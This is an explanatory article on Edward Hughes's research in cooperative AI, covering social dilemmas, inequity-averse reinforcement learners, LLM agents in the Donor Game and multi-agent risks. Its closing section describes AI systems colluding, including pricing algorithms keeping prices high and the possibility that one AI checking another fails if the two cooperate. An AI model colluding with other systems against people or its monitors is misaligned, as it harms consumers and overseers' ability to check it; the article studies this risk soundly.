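# Edward Hughes on cooperative AI, multi-agent learning and open-endedness

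## Edward Hughes's career and the aims of cooperative AI

Edward Hughes is an artificial intelligence researcher who studies how learning systems interact with one another and with people. He worked at Google DeepMind for about a decade and is now Chief Scientist of Inherent, a London company he co-founded to build AI that does research. Most of his work is on cooperative AI and open-endedness. Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems, people and institutions find ways to improve their joint welfare. Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing things that are both novel and learnable to a given observer. He has done nearly all of this work in groups, some of them large, so the views in the papers are shared.

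Hughes came to AI from physics, with a doctorate from Queen Mary University of London that applied string theory to particle scattering. At DeepMind, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ed Hughes*, he wrote the final implementation of Genie 1, a model that generates interactive worlds, and contributed to AlphaProof, which writes computer-checkable mathematical proofs. He also co-led its AI Scientist team with Louis Kirsch, according to *Inherent* by Radical Ventures, which later invested in them. He was still at DeepMind when Air Street Press advertised his June 2025 talk in *Edward Hughes (Google DeepMind) to speak at RAAIS 2025*.

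Inherent launched publicly in late May 2026 with $50 million of seed funding. Tech.eu's *London-based AI lab Inherent emerges from stealth with $50m raise* (2026) names Index Ventures and Radical Ventures as the lead investors, and Hughes, Kirsch, Tantum Collins and Kaloyan Aleksiev as the founders. Hughes and Collins met through research on cooperative AI, and Collins went on to work on AI policy in the Biden White House. The company is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to weigh its effect on society alongside shareholder returns, as The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* (2026) explains. In August, Inherent released *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which introduced Faraday, an agent that reproduces results from published papers.

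Hughes is also a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, whose page *Edward Hughes* dates his current appointment from March 2024 to February 2027. He advises the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field and published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report he co-wrote. The foundation began in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million. It now names Macroscopic Ventures as the donor, and The Next Web also lists the firm among Inherent's investors.

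### Reward and the social dilemma

Much of Hughes's earlier work used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events, such as one point for reaching a target or minus one for a crash. The agent starts by acting roughly at random, and over many rounds the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to high total reward more likely. Each agent learns only from its own reward unless the designers also include other agents' rewards. This hardly matters when there is a single agent, but with several it can lead to bad outcomes even when the learning algorithm works correctly.

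Five players each start with 10 units and decide how much to put into a common pot. The pot is then doubled and split equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each unit contributed therefore gives every player 0.4 units, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the other four gain 1.6 between them.

If all five players give their 10 units, the pot of 50 doubles to 100 and pays out 20 each. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. If four give and one holds back, the pot of 40 doubles to 80 and pays everybody 16, so the givers end with 16 and the fifth player with 26. Holding back leaves a player 6 units better off than giving, whatever the other four choose. Five reinforcement learners that play this game for long enough will therefore all learn to hold back, and each will finish with 10 instead of 20.

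This is a social dilemma because each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The same dilemma exists with *n* players and a pot multiplied by *r*, whenever *r* is between 1 and *n*. If *r* is below 1, giving wastes resources, and if it is above *n*, the giver profits, so self-interest already favors giving.

In the pot game, players see the full result at once, but many real dilemmas unfold more slowly. Suppose the five players are fishing, and a fish left in the water today becomes two fish that they will share later. Each player can still take 1 now or leave it and get 0.4 back, but the 0.4 arrives after a delay. This is an intertemporal social dilemma, in which the selfish act benefits the player at once and harms the group later.

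The delay causes two problems for a learning agent. First, reinforcement learning algorithms usually discount future reward, for instance by multiplying it by 0.99 for every step of waiting, so after a hundred steps the agent's 0.4 counts for only about 0.15. Second, the agent has to learn from experience that today's empty net is connected to what it did a hundred steps ago. Four other agents were also fishing and learning, so the stock may well have collapsed even when this one held back. Restraint then looks useless to the agent. In 2018, Hughes experimented with inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, to try to help learners overcome this kind of problem.

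### What *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* asks for

Two years after those experiments, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that problems of this kind deserved their own research field. Hughes is the second of eight authors. The first, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and the other seven, including Collins, were affiliated with DeepMind. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, the foundation credits two works co-written by Graepel, the last of the eight, with launching the field. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* is probably one of them.

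Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI narrowly, as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They tied the definition to a problem because they feared the term would otherwise become hard to distinguish from "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI. They also describe the field as a bet that people who work on game theory, machine translation, voting rules and self-driving cars would learn something new from talking to each other about cooperation.

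They argue, in part, that machine learning research had focused on the wrong games. Its famous successes in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft were all in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are mathematically convenient because a player can compute a strategy with a guaranteed worst case, but they give the players no reason to cooperate. Hughes and his co-authors checked this impression by sorting papers by keyword and counting citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, around 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to research on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They describe the keyword method as rough, but a gap that wide would probably remain even if some papers were misclassified.

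They also point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two options each can face, the overwhelming majority of which contain some common interest. This argument is weaker because the catalogue counts possible payoff tables rather than the situations people get into. For the real world, they offer only their belief that pure conflict is relatively rare there too.

Most of the paper is about four capabilities. The first is understanding, which means predicting what others will do or knowing what they want. The paper's example is two researchers, Row and Column, who are each choosing a problem to work on. Column prefers problem C whatever happens, while Row is equally happy with C or D as long as they work together. Both would do best on C. But if Row doesn't know Column's preference, Row may pick D in case Column does, and they end up working apart. With the payoffs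 in the paper, Row should choose C only if Row thinks it at least about 52% likely that Column will. The researchers can fail to work together just because Row doesn't know what Column prefers, even though neither is selfish or dishonest.

Communication can help when both sides know all the payoffs but still struggle to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and anyone who settles for hare gets 0. Both would prefer to hunt the stag together, but each risks ending up hunting it alone. If one can say "stag" and be understood, the other should believe it, because a hunter who planned to chase hare would get 0 either way and so would gain nothing by lying. Communication is much less useful where interests conflict. For example, two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve, may still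 crash even if they can talk.

Commitment is for cases where knowledge and communication are not enough to secure cooperation. The authors use the Prisoner's Dilemma as an example. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player therefore gets half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, and both know this. If one player can make a binding promise to cooperate if, and only if, the other does, the other player gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, which removes the dilemma. Such promises are hard to construct, but they do exist. The authors cite the compact under which American states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

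That leaves institutions, which in the paper range from unwritten norms to courts and governments. In a file-sharing network, for example, users may begin by refusing to share with people who never share, and the designers may later write that rule into the software, which then slows down freeloaders. In the five-player pot, if a rule reliably fined players more than 6 units for keeping the full 10, giving would be in their own interest. Dafoe and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

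The four often overlap. A contract is a commitment, for example, but it depends on a court to enforce it. Preparing for a pandemic, one of the paper's two running examples, needs all four: governments have to agree on a fair division of costs, report outbreaks honestly, keep their promises to share supplies, and build the bodies that coordinate all this. More of a capability does not always mean more cooperation. The paper mentions evidence that people in public goods games, such as the five-player pot, may contribute more when they have to decide quickly, presumably because some players who have time to think notice the 6 units they would gain by not contributing.

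### Cooperation and alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's preferences match what a human intends. Dafoe and colleagues call this "vertical" coordination because the human is the only principal, and their preferences take priority over the machine's. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" coordination among several principals, all of whose preferences count. Researchers take those preferences as given and study what the parties can achieve together. When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have the same preferences, which is an easy, extreme case of cooperation.

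The pot shows why the authors think the second problem would remain even if the first were solved. If alignment succeeded completely, five people who each care about their own return could send five perfectly obedient agents to play for them. Each agent would keep its 10 units, as its owner would wish, and each owner would end up with 10 rather than 20. Aligning each agent better with its owner would not change this. The agents would need some way to bargain or make binding commitments, and the authors argue that alignment research gives bargaining, trust and commitment relatively little attention.

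The argument seems sound, but it also applies in reverse. A field that takes preferences as given has no basis for rejecting bad ones. AI systems that cooperated well in pursuit of goals no human wanted would satisfy the definition, as far as their own joint welfare was concerned. Dafoe and colleagues rightly describe alignment as the complement of their field, since cooperative skill is worth having assuming somebody else has dealt with the goals.

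### Exclusion, coercion and the replies

The authors devote a section to how their own programme could do harm. The simplest way is exclusion, where cooperation benefits those who take part but may harm others. Criminals use reputation systems on hidden marketplaces to trust one another, and bidders at an auction can agree to keep the price down. Economists and lawyers had already warned that pricing algorithms might make it easier for firms to collude, meaning to cooperate in ways that harm others, without communicating directly. Society forbids many kinds of cooperation for reasons like these, including sharing answers in an exam.

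Coercion is the more difficult concern because it draws on the same skills as cooperation. Someone who understands what another party wants also understands where that party is weak. Learning to send messages that others take as honest teaches most of the skills needed to lie well. A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. The authors add that cooperation often rests on coercion, since a contract holds because breaking it brings punishment, and that rivalry between groups may be one of the better ways to teach cooperation within them. It may therefore be difficult to train cooperative skills without also training coercive ones.

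They reply with the hypothesis that large and *broadly distributed* increases in cooperative competence tend to do more good than harm, and they give three reasons. First, cooperation by definition directly benefits those who take part, while the harm to outsiders is a second-order effect that will often be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Third, evolution and history, from single cells to multicellular bodies and from tribes to states, appear to have favoured larger cooperative structures over smaller parasitic ones.

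This is reassuring only to the extent that cooperative ability is "broadly distributed". The first two reasons are much weaker if one company, or one group of AI systems, becomes good at cooperating well before everybody else. The authors concede that the cancelling argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive coercion, they rely on deterrence and on the observation that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, but a few decades of one technology is limited evidence. The historical argument also has a gap, because larger states often grew by conquering smaller ones. Their success shows that such structures are effective, but not much about how the people left outside them fared.

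Perhaps for this reason, the authors also ask whether some skills favour cooperation, so that researchers could work on those first. One candidate is cheap talk, communication that binds nobody and does not directly affect payoffs, because an agent that gets no benefit from listening can ignore it. Contracts that need every party's consent may also favour cooperation more than commitments that one side can make alone. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since made this a funding principle called differential progress. It wants to support work that advances cooperative capabilities relative to those that also serve deception or threats. Applying the principle requires telling the two apart in advance. The foundation's own examples of skills that can help or harm cooperation are understanding other agents and making commitments, two of the four capabilities that the authors set out to build.

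## Inequity aversion and other ways to make learning agents cooperate

Villages often keep a shared fishery or irrigation system going for generations, although classical models of rational choice predict that such cooperation is impossible. One explanation from behavioural economics is that many people dislike unequal outcomes, sometimes even those that favour them. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) tested whether the same dislike would help reinforcement learners cooperate. Hughes is the first of its twelve authors.

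### Cleanup and Harvest

The experiments used two games in which five agents move around a small grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees only a window of 15 by 15 squares around it and earns 1 point for every apple it collects.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field while a river some distance away fills with waste. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and at the start of each round it is so dirty that none grow. An agent has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns it nothing. Each of the five agents does best if the others clean while it stays in the field, but if all five stay, no apples grow.

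In Harvest, the apples are there from the start, and the danger is that agents pick them too fast. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple if at least three apples remain close by. The chance falls to 2% with two apples nearby, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If agents strip an area bare, no more apples grow there for the rest of the round.

In both games, an agent can also fine another agent, which costs it 1 point and the target 50.

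To check that these were real social dilemmas, Hughes and his colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect and measured their earnings. In Harvest, for example, they prevented the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. Everybody earned more when all five cooperated than when none did, but agents could still gain by defecting. Ordinary reinforcement learners failed to find good outcomes for the group in either game.

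### The formula and its two weights

The authors adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. If *N* players earn *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the value of the outcome to player *i* is:

*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over all the other players *j*. The α term penalizes having less than others (disadvantageous inequity), and the β term penalizes having more (advantageous inequity). The authors compare them to envy and guilt, though in the agents they are only numbers that the program subtracts from the reward. Together they make up an intrinsic reward, which designers or evolution add to the environment's reward.

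Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. Suppose one of five agents earns 10 and the other four earn 2 each. The top earner is 8 ahead of every other agent, so guilt subtracts 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 and leaves it a subjective reward of 9.6. Each of the others is 8 behind one agent and level with three, an average gap of 2, so envy subtracts 5 × 2 = 10 and lowers its reward from 2 to −8. Fehr and Schmidt also expected envy to outweigh guilt in most people, though the evidence for this is mixed.

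The original formula assumes that all players receive their payoffs at the same time. In Cleanup, one agent may eat an apple at step 40 and another at step 43, so comparing their rewards at any single step would be misleading. The program therefore keeps a running total for each agent that gradually fades. At every step, it multiplies the old total by a number slightly below 1 and adds whatever the agent has just earned. The envy and guilt terms compare these totals, and every agent can see everyone else's.

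The fading total probably also explains how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can change behaviour. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a factor of 0.975 per step in the same two games. One apple therefore adds 1 to the total at first, then 0.975, then about 0.95, and so on, which sums to 40. If the other agents have nothing, the apple gives its owner 1 point once, but guilt subtracts 0.05 × 40 = 2 points over time, or about 1.4 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so the apple is not worth taking unless the others get some too.

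### Guilt solved Cleanup and envy solved Harvest

When all five agents had the guilt term, they learned to solve Cleanup. Two of them consistently cleaned the river, and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help in this way. Hughes and colleagues argue that an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt fastest by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. An envious agent can fine whoever is ahead, but a fine does not make cleaning more attractive.

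In Harvest, guilt helped only a little even when all five agents had it, whereas a single envious agent was enough to keep the apples growing. It fined the agents that picked too much, and they learned to hold back. Fines suit this game because agents only have to refrain from overpicking, and the fine arrives just when they fail to. However, the group lost a huge amount of reward to the fines.

Hughes and his colleagues argue that inequity aversion works partly by getting around the delay that makes these dilemmas hard to learn, because guilt or a fine comes almost immediately. To test this, they delayed the intrinsic reward, and its benefit disappeared. This is good evidence for their explanation, since the agents had the same preferences as before and only the timing of the penalty changed.

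Guilt only worked when a large share of the group had it. In the paper's simplified model, a cooperator earns *c* in the short run and a defector earns a larger amount *d*. Guilt reduces the defector's reward by β(*d* − *c*) times the share of the group that is cooperating. If nobody cooperates, nobody is ahead and guilt has no effect.

Envy can work even when only one agent is envious, but it is not a preference for cooperation. In a side experiment, two agents were in separate rooms, and one agent had twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Pressing it earned nothing. Selfish learners left it alone, but envious agents pressed it. Envy probably helped in Harvest because the agents that were ahead were usually the ones picking too fast. In a game where the richest agent had worked hardest, envy could do harm.

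The method also requires every agent to see what the others earn, which is often impossible outside a simulation. The authors acknowledge that their guilty agents are quite exploitable, since a selfish agent can keep collecting apples while the others clean. They also had to choose by hand how many agents of each kind to include.

One of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, had also raised the problem of exploitation. The reviewer asked whether guilt was a bad idea for designers who control only some of the agents, and why designers who control all of them shouldn't just reward every agent for the group's total. The authors answer that agents with a group reward get credit for apples they had no part in producing, so some learn to do nothing, and that designers may not know everyone's rewards anyway. Another reviewer suspected cherry-picking, but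 became more favourable after the authors replied. The suspicion was reasonable, because each kind of aversion clearly solved only one of the two games, so a designer would have to know in advance which kind of dilemma the agents would face.

### Other rewards, contracts and markets

Between 2018 and 2022, Hughes and colleagues tried several ways to get around these limits. He is the first author of the work on contracts, the last author of the work on supply chains, and one of several co-authors on the rest.

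Wang and colleagues used evolution to set the weights in the agents' reward formulas. The formulas tended to favor selfish behavior when each agent evolved its own. When all five players in a round shared one formula, and evolution selected formulas by the group's total score, the agents did as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion, though they still had to see one another's rewards.

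The mix of agents also matters. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues gave agents different preferences about how to divide reward between themselves and others. In Cleanup, the median return was 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. All-altruist groups could earn a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it while the others did the work.

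Agents can also learn to cooperate without seeing what others earn. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) rewarded each agent for changing what others were likely to do next, compared with what those others would have done on average if the agent had acted differently. In one run of Cleanup, one agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so others could tell from its movements that apples had appeared. In a later version, each agent learned to predict the others just by watching them. The authors warn that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways.

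Reciprocity makes exploitation less rewarding. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained one selfish agent with four imitators, which received an intrinsic reward for matching the selfish agent's recent level of helpfulness. In Cleanup, the selfish agent learned to lead cleaning trips, because the imitators would also clean less if it did. When the researchers replaced the imitators with copies of the selfish agent and continued training, the copies soon cleaned much less. The agent had learned that cleaning brought it more reward among imitators, and it had no lasting preference for cleaning.

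Contracts let agents rely on each other even if they don't care about fairness. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) studied what they call alliance dilemmas, competitions in which two players can beat a third by working together, but each may gain by betraying the other. In their game Gifting, three players take turns to give away or discard one of their own chips, and the player with the most chips at the end wins. Ordinary learners discarded all their chips and tied. When two of the agents could sign binding contracts, they swapped chips and shared the win. The third agent, which could not sign contracts, got nothing, which is the exclusion that Dafoe and colleagues warned about in the same year.

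Researchers can also change the agents' surroundings instead of their rewards. In *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity*, Bakker, Everett and colleagues (2021) simulated a supply chain in which four agents each run a station, and repairing a broken station takes two agents. Neighbours learned to repair each other's stations without any built-in concern for others. When the researchers put in an agent that had never learned to help, its neighbour stopped helping it.

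In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson, Hughes and colleagues gave agents different tastes and abilities and let them offer each other fruit. The agents learned to barter, and their prices mostly responded to supply and demand in the textbook way. Some became merchants, buying fruit where it was cheap and carrying it to where it was expensive. Bartering is a milder problem than Cleanup because both sides of a trade can gain straight away, and neither has to make a sacrifice for the group.

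### Training partners for people

The agents in these experiments learned and played with other agents. Playing with people is harder, because agents that train only with one another develop habits that new partners do not share. One remedy is to record people playing, train a model to imitate them, and let the agent practise with the model, but collecting the recordings is slow and expensive.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cooperate with people without using data from human players. They first trained a set of agents to play a two-player cooking game, each with a copy of itself. They saved versions of these agents from different points in training, including early ones that still played badly. They then trained a new agent to score as well as it could when partnered with these saved versions. It had to adapt to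 partners with different habits and levels of skill, as it would with people.

In a trial with human partners, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents from three other methods, including one that had practised with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred it to all three. In this game, practising with varied partners worked better than practising with such a model. But both cooks share the goal of serving dishes, so the trial measured coordination and could not show whether the agent would still cooperate if it could gain by exploiting its partner.

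### How well language models coordinate

The agents in these experiments were small networks that learned one game from scratch, sometimes over hundreds of millions of steps. Many researchers now study LLM agents, which are large language models set up to take actions over many steps. These agents can talk to each other from the start and do not have to discover by accident that others might help them, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they often coordinated badly.

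Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, gave two agents different halves of the same maze and required them to agree on every move. They tested 32 models, and most did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves. Some failures were basic misunderstandings, as when two Grok-3 agents exchanged coordinates without establishing whether the row or the column came first. Much of this gap closed when a stronger model began the conversation and then handed over to a weaker one, so a good part of the difficulty seems to be agreeing on terms early.

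*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a much longer test in which teams explore, craft tools, trade and fight in a survival world. Some tasks require several agents to act at once or in quick succession. On the hardest setting, 13 models earned about 6% of the available reward on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward for coordination without training in the game, while the best reinforcement learners earned 17.6% after a billion training steps.

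GPT-5.4 was close to Gemini on the ordinary tasks, with 11.8% of the reward against 13.8%, but earned only 4.2% for coordination, so a model could be good at the game without being good at playing it with others. Communication made the largest difference of any feature the authors varied. Three authors also played one session on the hardest setting and earned 22.1% of the total reward in 455 of the 10,000 available steps. They knew the game unusually well, but their score shows that much better teamwork is possible.

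Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, so these scores probably understate what LLM agents can do today. The tests also leave out most of the temptation to act selfishly that makes Cleanup and Harvest difficult. An agent in the maze gains nothing by letting its partner down, and ALEM normally gives coordination bonuses only to the agents that take part. A model could therefore do well on both tests and still leave the other agents to clean the river in Cleanup.

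## How cooperation evolves among language-model agents, and when it is dangerous

People rarely solve shared problems like Cleanup from scratch. They copy what others do, change it a little and keep what works. The resulting change in a population's behaviour is called cultural evolution. Hughes first studied copying in reinforcement learners, and later the whole process in LLM agents.

### Learning by watching an expert

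In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023), Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained an agent to copy an expert in real time on tasks it had not seen before. Hughes is one of the eighteen authors, who are listed alphabetically. The team released an earlier version in 2022 as *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*.

The agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape containing coloured spheres. It earns 1 point for entering a sphere in the right order and loses 1 for entering one out of order. The order changes every round, and the agent has to work it out. Five spheres allow 24 circuits, of which only two earn points (the correct one and its reverse), so a random guess succeeds one time in twelve.

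During training, a bot scripted to follow the correct order was present some of the time and then vanished. The agent got no reward for copying the bot, but it had a memory, and the researchers also trained it to predict where the bot was, which taught it to watch the bot. Agents that lacked the memory, the bot or the prediction training scored nothing.

To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, the researchers compared its scores with the expert there throughout (*full*), there for the first half (*half*) and absent (*solo*):

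Transmission = ½ × (*full* − *solo*)/*expert* + ½ × (*half* − *solo*)/*expert*

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that only follows scores 20 if the expert stays throughout and 10 if the expert leaves halfway, which gives 0.75. An agent that remembers the route scores 20 both times, which gives 1. An agent that ignores the expert gets 0, however well it does the task.

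In a small, flat world, the measure rose to 0.75 during training, approached 1, and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. By then, the agent could find the order by trial and error and was slightly more efficient than the bot. Agents trained without an expert never learned to find the order, so copying seems to have helped the agent learn to do it alone.

In 1,000 trials, the expert went round the circuit in one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way every time. The agent could also copy a human, though the researchers tested only one, a member of their own team. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied that too and kept following it after the expert had left. The researchers blame the training, in which every expert was nearly perfect, and suggest adding worse experts so that agents learn whom to copy.

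### The Donor Game

A culture needs variation and selection as well as copying to evolve. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) combined all three to see whether LLM agents would develop norms of cooperation. Aron Vallinder, the first author, was an independent researcher.

They used the Donor Game, in which a donor can benefit from giving only through its reputation. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round they are paired at random, one as donor and one as recipient, and each agent switches roles in the next round. The donor gives up any amount it likes, and the recipient gets double. Suppose a donor with 74 units gives half to a recipient with 56. The donor drops to 37 and the recipient rises to 130, so their combined total rises from 130 to 167.

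If nobody gives, every agent finishes the 12 rounds with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, each recipient goes from 10 units to 30 in the first round, and that amount then doubles in each of the other 11 rounds. Half the agents finish with 61,440 units and the rest with nothing, for an average of 30,720.

In theory, reputation can make giving worthwhile. If a donor gives up *c* and the recipient gains *b*, a rule of giving only to generous players holds up against free riders when *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance that the donor knows the recipient's record. Here *b* is twice *c*, so donors need to know the record more than half the time. But players who give to everyone do just as well as players who check, and if most players stop checking, free riders can return. Norms that prevent this treat a refusal as justified when the recipient was stingy. To apply such a norm, a donor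 also has to know about the recipient's past partners.

Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed each donor what share of its units the recipient had last given away, what share the recipient's partner in that exchange had given in the round before, and so on, for up to three rounds. They say no two agents met twice. This can't be exactly right, since each of the twelve agents had only eleven possible partners for twelve rounds, but a donor that saw only this history would have had little chance to return a favour directly.

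Before the game, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After the game, the six agents with the most units survived, and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own modified versions. Each run lasted ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes did five runs for each of three models. All agents in a run used the same model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose agents clearly became richer, on average, over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash's agents gained little at best, and in several runs their wealth rose and then crashed. GPT-4o's agents became poorer in all five runs. In each model's best run, the share that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by an average of 1.65% for GPT-4o.

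The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to give 40% at first and then the average of the gifts in the chain. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, weighted each gift in the chain differently and gave less to agents that had given under 24%. It also planned to be more generous near the end of the game, but agents never knew when the end was coming, so some of the added complexity had no effect. The opening gift in GPT-4o's example strategies fell from 20% to 6%.

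In a second version, donors could also punish recipients, spending *x* units to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's. Claude's average rose, GPT-4o's hardly changed, and Gemini's fell substantially because its agents punished in 14.29% of encounters. Fines had reduced rewards in a similar way in Harvest. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or a handful of times across all five runs. Perhaps the threat was enough, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be partly luck.

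### How far to trust the result

Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but two of its five runs failed to produce one. In those two, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% of its units on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group won't become cooperative if its initial generosity is below some threshold. The results fit that explanation, but five runs are very few for locating a threshold. A Claude run cost only about $10, and the supplement plots ten more.

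Sudden shifts of this kind are a main interest of Barfuss, Flack, Hughes and eleven co-authors (2025), who argue in *Collective cooperative intelligence* for combining multi-agent learning with the study of complex systems. They propose replacing noisy learning algorithms with simple equations for how agents' strategies change, so that researchers can find tipping points without running thousands of simulations. In their example, two agents share an environment that may collapse, and each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse at every step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step and so takes 100 steps on average. Such models are much simpler than a group of LLM agents, but they could at least help researchers decide where to look for a tipping point.

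It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New agents rewrote the survivors' advice, and if Claude tends to make advice more generous when rewriting it, cooperation would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes say their data are consistent with this possibility.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in a different experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents did arithmetic, and those that went bankrupt were replaced by agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts. When the researchers instead removed and copied agents at random, as a control, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but a drift of that size could easily be mistaken for adaptation in an experiment without a control.

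Another limit is that the Donor Game is well known, and one model's training data may have covered it more than another's. Real agents will also meet agents built on other models, which never happened in these experiments. The broad pattern was the same whether recipients got 1.5 or 3 times what donors gave up. But when donors saw only one step of the chain, cooperation grew less among Claude's agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared.

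All three models are now out of date. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer ones in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. In a simulation, twelve players then copied the more successful types until one type took over. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest rate, with cooperative strategies winning 70% of runs under one prompt.

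Zúñiga Bolívar points out that this reverses OpenAI's last place in the Donor Game and suggests that the model's generation matters. The game may matter more, because GPT-4o was not the uncooperative model in the earlier study he extended either. Under the basic prompt in that study, cooperative strategies won 53% of runs for GPT-4o and 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He also cites work with hundreds of agents in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) follows a suggestion by Vallinder and Hughes and adds public gossip to a donation game. For now, the Donor Game results are better evidence that groups of agents can behave very differently from one another than that one company's models are more cooperative than another's.

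### When cooperation is the problem

Vallinder and Hughes end by warning that they would not want agents representing different firms to cooperate in fixing prices. They leave open how to build agents that develop cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against people's laws or interests. Agents could not learn this difference from the Donor Game, because it has no outsiders to harm.

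Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) place this concern among others in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Hughes co-led the section on conflict, and the 44 authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. They distinguish three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to work together. In one experiment, two models learned different countries' driving rules and then had to make way for an ambulance. They blocked it in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training.
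- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the five-player pot.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when they shouldn't. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high.

More cooperative skill should help with the first two and may make the third worse, as Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020. Collusion matters for AI safety in particular because many safety proposals use one AI system to check another, and these proposals may fail if the two systems cooperate.

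Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback between systems that adapt to each other, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new security weaknesses. Some can cause failures without anyone intending harm. For example, when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in different styles, the share of factual questions it could answer from them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth version.

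Selection can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody rewarded. In another of Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, agents received the same pay for right and wrong answers but were charged for every word-like unit of text they wrote. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that led to shorter working also led to more mistakes. The agents did not know the market's rules, so they could not have been gaming them. The researchers had chosen a case where they expected this link, but such a link might be much harder to foresee in a real market.

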